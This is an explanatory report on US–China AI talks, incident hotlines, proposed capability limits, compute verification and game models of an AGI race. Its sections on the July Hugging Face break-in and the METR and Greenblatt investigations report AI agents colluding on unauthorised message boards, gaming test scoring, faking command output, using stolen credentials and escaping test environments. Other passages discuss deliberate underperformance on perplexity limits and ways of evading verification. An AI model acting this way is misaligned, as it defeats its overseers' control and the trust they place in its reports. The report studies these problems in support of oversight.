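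The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the US proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Attaching AI to the trade talks gives officials a regular place to meet, but a tariff dispute could interrupt both. Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

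At their Washington summit later that month, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue, to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". The American version also refers to "super intelligence", while the Chinese version keeps the ordinary term. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so it covers present-day models as well as AI far beyond human ability.

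Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the Trump-Xi summit produced "no specific new AI developments", according to Jordan Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. White House science office director Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

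### The exchange due in November

China seems to have expected detailed work in November. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that Chinese negotiators had run short of time in September and planned to discuss specific problems at the next session. It suggested that the two countries start with a common scale of risk, including a definition of serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen to a country that failed to report. It also called for more countries to take part.

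Bessent described the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Exchanging practices would show each government how the other tests its models, but not necessarily the results.

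The two agendas overlap on incident reports. But a penalty for failing to report would make voluntary reporting mandatory, and including more countries would be a step towards the global governance that Kratsios rejects.

It is unclear whether the exchange took place. The governments had still not announced a date on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later for about an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue.

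As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced a session or any result from one. Officials may have held one privately in Shenzhen, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither government has published a definition of an incident or a start date for the channel.

Bessent did announce one Shenzhen result, which concerned weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then, much more narrowly, that no *major* operation should begin without a human. Xinhua's account omits the pledge. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. An officer who spends a few seconds approving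 targets chosen by AI might satisfy either version.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why sceptics expect little from a hotline

Supporters of the incident channel often compare it with the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet diplomats in Washington had relied on a telegraph company's messenger to collect their reports. Lawfare notes that leaders later used the line during the Six Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

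China's record is less encouraging. Washington and Beijing have agreed on several crisis links, but Beijing rarely uses them in a crisis, according to War on the Rocks. The publication still argues that the effort is worthwhile, because in 1950 the United States received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War and failed to ask Beijing about them, with disastrous results. *Call me maybe*, an investigation for philanthropic donors into hotlines, finds a clear theory of how they should help but little empirical evidence that they do.

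AI incidents may also be harder to interpret than missile launches. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two governments have no shared criteria for warning each other and no common understanding of how to respond. Either could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack.

In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI training and evaluation exercise, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Had it entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead of those of an American ally, Beijing would have had to decide whether an American agency was behind it. A warning could have helped only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and told Washington, and Beijing had believed the explanation.

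A government also has a reason to stay silent about an accident, since describing it may reveal what an unreleased model can do. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that would not expose sensitive details. This would let officials build some trust before they need the channel in an emergency.

### The Manchester Compact and the American position

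Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. In a speech on 30 November, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control.

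Disclosure and independent checks would go further than anything the United States and China agreed in 2026. But the compact is still only a proposal, and Burnham has not said what a country would lose by ignoring it. Britain would also be starting without a dedicated AI law. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), in Business Quarter, reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

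The larger obstacle is the United States. According to Stan, it has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump's statements have varied. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", and after meeting Xi he said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is". In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

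These statements leave some room for domestic rules and narrow deals with China, but very little for an international body that could inspect American companies.

### The July break-in and calls to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was supposed to have isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

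The break-in gave people at AI companies a concrete example of lost control at a time when AI was already doing much of their research. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments could then decide whether to use those tools to slow down.

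Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed a law for the leading American developers. It would require them to assess risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories, and would let the government block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

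The waiting period would apply even to models that a company keeps for itself. How far it sets research back depends on how much faster the new model would make that research. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would triple it. During a 90-day wait, the company completes 180 days' worth of ordinary research instead of 270. It could make up the difference in 30 days at the new speed, so the wait sets its research back by 30 days. If the new model would instead multiply the speed by ten, the same wait would set research back by 72 days.

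*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at about eight months. If China ignored the rule and nothing else changed, that lead would cover about eight waits at the smaller delay per wait, but three at the larger one. A purely American law would therefore gain little time, like Plan C in *AI 2040*, though it could serve as the domestic first step that Kokotajlo recommends.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Testing rules can burden newcomers more than large companies. But the waiting period would set back the company with the strongest model most, so it is hard to explain as a leader's attempt to protect its position.

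### A limit on how well AI predicts text

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

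Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers show the model a passage and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a passage begins "The talks will resume" and continues "in Geneva next week".

| Actual next word | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
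|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Geneva | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| next | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| week | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| All four multiplied | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, so the proposed limit would be a score that models may not go below until their developer has shown adequate safeguards. A real test would use a lot of text that the models had not seen in training. Different models also split text into pieces of different sizes, so testers would have to convert the scores to a common unit.

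A limit on the finished model's performance has one clear advantage over the limits on training compute in the MIRI and MacAskill proposals. It would account for improvements in algorithms, which weaken compute limits, provided the test measured the right thing.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubts that perplexity is a good measure of a model's capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), he published Anthropic's own scores and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

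In the example, one way a developer could game the measure is to make model B give each likely word half its proper probability and spread the remainder over thousands of unlikely words. B's perplexity would double to about 4, the same as A's, but B would still rank the likely words in the same order. The developer could undo the change whenever it used the model. Testers could probably detect a trick this crude by adjusting the probabilities themselves, but they would have to look for deliberate underperformance, and most AI tests are designed for developers who want a high score.

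Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is more serious, because a developer could exploit it without cheating. Practice at programming or research can make a model much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company close to the limit would have good reason to focus on that practice. A badly chosen limit could therefore encourage the kind of training that helped make Agent-4 misaligned in *AI 2027*.

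A combination of tests would be harder to evade than perplexity alone, but companies would have to agree on how to score a model that was excellent at biology and mediocre at programming. Each would prefer a scoring system that favoured its own models. Still, Kaplan disputed the measure and offered to work on a better one, so OpenAI and Anthropic are at least arguing over how to set a limit.

### From talking to binding checks

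| Step | What participants would do | Who would check | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Exchange views | Nobody | One session in September; no later one announced |
| Exchange of testing practices | Share methods | Nobody | Expected by Bessent |
| Incident channel | Warn each other | Nobody | Agreed, without a published procedure |
| Military pledge | Keep humans involved in major operations | Nobody | Announced by Bessent |
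| Manchester Compact | Disclose risks and accept independent checks | Not yet decided | Proposed for 2027 |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Show safeguards before passing each limit | Not yet decided | Proposed |
| Amodei's law | Accept tests, waiting periods and government vetoes | Outside evaluators and the US government | Proposed |

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to steps that nobody would check. Even the strictest proposal, Amodei's law, would let Americans inspect American companies but give China no way to confirm the results.

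The incident channel resembles the secure lines of communication in the second stage of MIRI's six-stage path to a halt. But the United States and China have skipped the first stage's cyberattack pledge and chip tracking, and they have not agreed to announce large training runs to each other.

The Centre for Future Generations warned that meaningful cooperation might become possible only after a serious incident. Trump and Xi's governments agreed to talk in May, before the Hugging Face break-in, so agreeing to talk evidently did not require such an incident. In the centre's Diplomacy scenario, one rogue AI agent is enough to bring governments together. The Hugging Face break-in led to a lawsuit, an open letter and several proposals, but no limits on AI. To agree on limits, governments may need more time or a much worse accident than the scenario assumes.

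*AI 2027* looks too pessimistic about company leaders in one respect. The executives in the scenario argue against a pause because China is close behind, while several of their real counterparts have publicly asked for a slower pace. But Amodei wants a law and OpenAI wants an agreement, and either would also bind competitors. This is consistent with the scenario, in which competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone.

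Public support for limits can also coexist with secrecy. A capability limit that applied only at release would leave the most dangerous work hidden, as the ban in the Diplomacy scenario does. OpenAI's proposal would prevent this only if companies had to test their internal models against the limit and let someone outside the company see the scores.

The American position is closer to what *AI 2027* predicted. In the scenario, China raises arms control and Washington shows no interest. In 2026, Xi asked for safety coordination and Trump rejected global rules, although his government helped start the dialogue. In *AI 2040*, the president elected in 2028 makes the decision, so Trump does not have to change his mind. The scenario requires monitoring equipment that engineers have yet to develop, so the tools that employees asked for in July could determine how soon a more willing president could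 act.

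## What rival developers would have to prove to one another

A government that limits its own AI development will want evidence that its rivals are doing the same. The most convincing evidence would be the rivals' models, training code and data, but these are also what a spy would most like to steal. In *AI 2027*, China refuses to hand over its AI's weights even for a safety check. Developers therefore need ways to prove particular facts about a model without revealing the model.

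A government can be confident that a rival will keep its promises, whatever the rival wants, if inspectors would probably notice cheating. Confidence based on a belief that the rival wants to keep its promises could become misplaced after a change of leader.

### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines.

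In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the official explanation plausible, and no outsider could visit the city to settle the question. Researchers who visited in 1992 found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

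Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

Without inspections, the United States could not prove its own compliance either. It had ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, assumed this was a lie until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. American and British experts had visited Soviet sites in January 1991. Their hosts hid a good deal, but the experts saw enough to conclude that the sites had worked on weapons.

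### What the inspected side has to show

In both *AI 2027* and the Soviet case, a government cannot tell what its rival is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study led by RAND researchers, divides this problem into two tasks. A country has to show that it uses its declared compute as it claims, and that it does not use undeclared compute on a large scale.

A developer could fail the first task by lying about what its chips did, or by declaring forbidden work and hoping that nobody noticed. It could fail the second by running extra work at a known data centre or by building a hidden one. A sensible cheat would choose the method least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching each of the other three methods but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, they would have about a 30 per cent chance of catching such a developer.

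Hidden sites are likely to remain the weakest point. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors at known sites can monitor each chip and, if serious doubts remain, cut the power to the whole site.

### Six layers of checks

The RAND-led study describes six largely independent layers of checks. In principle, each could do both tasks on its own, so anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

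| Layer | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code, data and models the chips used | Skilled attackers can often break them | Basic versions exist, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs development |
| Analogue sensors, with partial re-runs | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Small breaches look like measurement error | Needs development |
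| Whistleblower programmes | Breaches that staff know about | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Breaches, even without the rival's cooperation | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence | Already in use |

Chips with a feature called secure boot start only with approved system software. That software could record what the chip does and sign the record with a secret key stored in the hardware. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it with Anthropic in a pilot of confidential safety tests.

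These features would give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but their security record is poor. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each country would also have to trust chips that the other might have designed or manufactured.

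Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems. The two countries could design them together, scan them for hidden functions and take apart a random sample. A network tap records some of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should produce. To capture all of this data, engineers would have to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device for this, but offers only a schematic design.

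Other devices could control chips as well as observe them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a more ambitious system, in which chips would begin a training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what should happen if a party fails to respond.

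Analogue sensors measure things such as power use and temperature. If a rack of chips draws much more power than its declared work requires, it may also be doing undeclared work. Sensors give only a rough idea of what that work is, so inspectors would also repeat samples of the declared work to check whether the results match.

Rival developers would need a computer that both sides trust. The RAND-led study suggests a small cluster with divided control. The inspecting side would supply and operate the chips so that it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and search people as they left. The cluster might release only "pass" or "fail".

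The three layers that rely on people need much less technology. Published papers list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and any of them might reveal a breach. Under a formal whistleblower programme, employees could privately read what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. Interviews could also expose people who did not intend to reveal anything.

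The Soviet programme's huge workforce kept it secret for well over a decade, which shows the risk of relying on people alone to reveal breaches. AI companies are also automating their research, so fewer people may know about future ones.

Physical inspections would support every layer. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and check that nobody had removed the monitoring devices, but they couldn't tell what the chips were computing just by looking at them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says countries could begin inspections immediately, and that greater access can often make up for missing technology.

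### Proving that a training run stayed under a limit

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with 100,000 H100s declares a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days and wants to prove that it kept to the limit without revealing its model. It could proceed as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the unfinished model, dividing the run into 10,000 equal segments. It immediately gives inspectors a hash of each saved copy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
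2. After the run, inspectors choose 60 segments at random, as well as the first one. The developer loads the saved copies, code and data for those segments into the trusted cluster.
3. The cluster checks the copies against the hashes, repeats the training and compares its results with the next saved copies. It allows for tiny differences, because chips do not all round numbers in the same way. It also counts the operations.
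4. Inspectors work out whether the data centre had enough time left over for a larger run.
5. The cluster reports only whether the developer passed.

The developer has to hand over the hashes during training so that it can't invent a history later. If it falsified 5 per cent of the segments, 60 random checks would miss all of them less than 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Inspectors always check the first segment because the developer might have started with a model it had already trained in secret.

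The fourth step is harder. Over 90 days, the data centre can supply 216 million chip-hours (100,000 × 24 × 90). If each H100 achieves 40 per cent of its peak of 990 trillion operations a second, the declared run takes about 56 million chip-hours.

Suppose inspectors confirm that another 150 million went to serving customers. They might do this by limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with very slow outside connections can answer customers' questions but can't contribute efficiently to a large training run.

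That leaves 10 million chip-hours unexplained. The most they could have added to the run is:

hidden FLOP = unexplained chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

At 40 per cent of peak speed, this comes to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would bring the total to 9.4 × 10²⁵, just under the limit. But if a cheat could reach 60 per cent, the hidden part would be 2.1 × 10²⁵, putting the total just over the limit. The developer would then have to account for more of its time, even if everything it had declared was true.

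Researchers have designed similar checks for commercial AI services. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), customers repeat blocks of training inside a secure part of a computer and compare the results with recorded hashes. They can check many blocks at once to keep the process manageable. A rival state would be a more difficult opponent, since it might break into the secure part or fake saved copies that pass the tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says researchers still need better ways to detect such fakes.

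Even a perfect check would prove only that the developer had kept to the limit. Governments would need separate evidence that the limit was low enough to prevent dangerous AI.

### Why ideas are harder to check than chips

MIRI's joint halt would restrict research as well as compute, and Plan A would ban some algorithms, so both would need ways to check what researchers are working on.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to make sure that researchers obey such restrictions. Eight are for covert projects, 12 for declared organisations, five for declared chips and three for stopping the spread of dangerous models and methods. A few, such as public statements by leaders, aren't really checks but could still discourage cheating.

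Chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, but researchers can carry ideas in their heads and often need little equipment to test them. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100e outside monitored sites, which is enough for much of this research.

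Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert group would want to test its methods on a bigger cluster. If that cluster were at a monitored site, inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code. Scher considers such inspections especially valuable, though they would not help against a group with a large hidden cluster of its own.

For declared organisations, Scher favours automated reviews. An AI system would read the organisation's code and experiment logs and alert inspectors only to forbidden work, without showing them the organisation's other secrets. But both sides would have to be confident that the system had access to everything, that nobody could trick it and that it wasn't sabotaging the check. Inspectors could also work at the laboratories full time, as they have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

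Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Search powers are less certain to work. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and that country has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Governments may be reluctant to accuse one another formally, even where a treaty makes it easy.

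Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to work on frontier AI, and guesses that a ban would reduce such work to 1–10 per cent of its previous level. If AI systems did most of the research, a covert project might need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and inspectors would have fewer people to interview. Scher also warns that governments could abuse the powers used to enforce a ban to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

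### Companies testing each other's models

AI companies have tried simpler checks on one another without waiting for a treaty. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) reports that its testers used Anthropic's public developer interface and that both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

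OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when users tried to override them, but were generally worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at resisting attempts to get around their safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. But Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, particularly when users tried to misuse them.

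The exchange showed that competitors can find and publish faults in each other's products without seeing the weights. But neither company tested the other's unreleased models, which matter most if a company is hiding its progress. OpenAI also cautioned that the tests put models in deliberately difficult situations, so the results do not show how often the models would misbehave in normal use.

### Outside evaluators

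METR saw much more in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it privately how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

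The companies had no right to veto the report, but they could redact private information about themselves, and any of them could have left the exercise without the public finding out. METR admits that it needs good relationships with the companies and that this affected some of its decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider especially relevant.

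An evaluator can also make redactions easier to trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report. Readers could not see the passages, but they had an outsider's judgement of the report that took the missing text into account. A rival government would want to help choose the evaluator.

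In August, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did not pay them. They spent six days at the company's offices, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reprinted.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports receiving about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' work and reasoning. These showed that the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of a command. The fakes were easy to spot, but they show that investigators can't assume an AI system's records are accurate.

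The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. The investigators could not question the internal model responsible for most of the attack, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers.

The investigators also relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to analyse the transcripts, although one of these models had played a small part in the attack. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong pointed to a footnote about an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code. The AI reviewer's account did not make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive. One reader argued against calling the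 investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse access next time.

That objection would be decisive if the investigators had cleared OpenAI of wrongdoing, but they published detailed evidence of serious misbehaviour by its agents. The limits on what they could examine are a greater problem. A treaty could use similar arrangements, but the inspectors themselves would need to choose the dates and models.

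### Whistleblowers and incident reports

In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three said he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

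The public evidence does not show who was right, but the dispute shows how easily a company's secrecy rules can conflict with outside checks. Employees need to know in advance what they may tell an evaluator, and someone other than their employer should decide whether they went too far. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

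Incident reports would let companies learn from their competitors' failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Investigators would look for the motives behind an agent's behaviour and how its training produced them. METR says Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped from restricted test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more across the major companies.

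These reports show that the problem isn't confined to one developer, but they leave out anything that a company failed to notice or chose not to disclose. SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it doesn't give their competitors a right to see those filings. If OpenAI had noticed the first message boards in May and told its competitors, they could have looked for the same behaviour in their own agents two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

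## What moves actors from one route to the other

Inspections and shared incident reports matter only if they change what rivals decide to do. Game models let a reader change one assumption at a time and see whether the decision changes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) presents a simple model of two countries, such as the United States and China, that each choose how fast to develop AGI.

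### RAND's two-country game

Each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. Exactly one reaches AGI first and receives a payoff *A*. The other can still adopt the technology later, so it receives a smaller payoff *B*.

If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country also costs both of them *c*, which stands for dangers such as losing control of AI, misuse and war. The average payoffs are:

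| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | Each gets 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | Country 1 gets *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*; Country 2 gets (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* |
| Country 1: accelerated | Country 1 gets (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*; Country 2 gets *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | Each gets 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Suppose Country 2 accelerates. Country 1 then bears the cost *c* whatever it does, so only its chance of winning matters. Accelerating raises that chance from *x* to 0.5, which is worth:

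*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

Since *g* is always positive, a country should accelerate whenever its rival does. If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 still gains *g* by accelerating, but it also brings the loss *c* on itself, so it comes out ahead only if *g* is greater than *c*.

When *g* is greater than *c*, both countries therefore accelerate, although each would be better off by *c* if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *g* is less than *c*, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, because each country wants to do what it expects the other to do.

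As an illustration, take *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, which makes *g* equal to 16. These numbers are invented.

| | Payoffs if *c* = 10 | Payoffs if *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for the faster country, 34 for the slower | 56 for the faster country, 24 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 40 each |

At the lower cost, each country would rather have 66 than 60, and 50 than 34, so both accelerate and end up with 50. At the higher cost, a country that can count on its rival's restraint prefers 60 to 56. But if it holds back and the rival doesn't, it gets 24 when it could have had 40. Let *r* be its confidence that the rival will hold back. It follows from the payoffs that holding back is the better choice only when:

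*r* > *g* ÷ *c*

In the example, that means more than 80 per cent confidence. If the cost rose to 32, just over 50 per cent would be enough.

The game has no separate choice between openness and secrecy. But a country that accelerates after promising to hold back has to hide what it is doing, so whatever tempts it to accelerate also tempts it to start a covert project.

### When repeated play makes restraint stable

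Countries can change their pace as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also let them play in rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that nobody reaches AGI and the game continues. Meanwhile, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Each earns *C* if both hold back and *D* if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone earns *F*.

A country can now threaten to respond. Under the strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger, both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Rearranging the condition that Abraham and colleagues derive, restraint is stable when:

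*c* + (*C* − *D*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(*F* − *D*)

The left-hand side is what a country that cheats loses by ending the cooperation, and the right-hand side is what it gains in the one round before its rival responds. If the returns from ordinary AI are the same at either pace, *C*, *D* and *F* cancel out and the condition becomes *c* > (1 − *p*)*g*. In the example with *c* = 10, restraint fails when the countries choose only once. With repeated choices, it holds as long as *p* is above 0.375, which means AGI has less than a 62.5 per cent chance of arriving in any round.

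In practice, a round lasts as long as a country needs to notice cheating and respond to it. In the example, a country would have a little over four years to do both if AGI had a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year, about 13 months if the chance were 60 per cent, and about five months if it were 90 per cent. Inspectors would have to work faster as AGI came closer.

Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, cooperation can last if *C* is greater than *D*. But *C* may not be greater, because companies that accelerate can sell better models sooner. If *D* is greater, a long wait makes restraint less attractive because the lost earnings add up.

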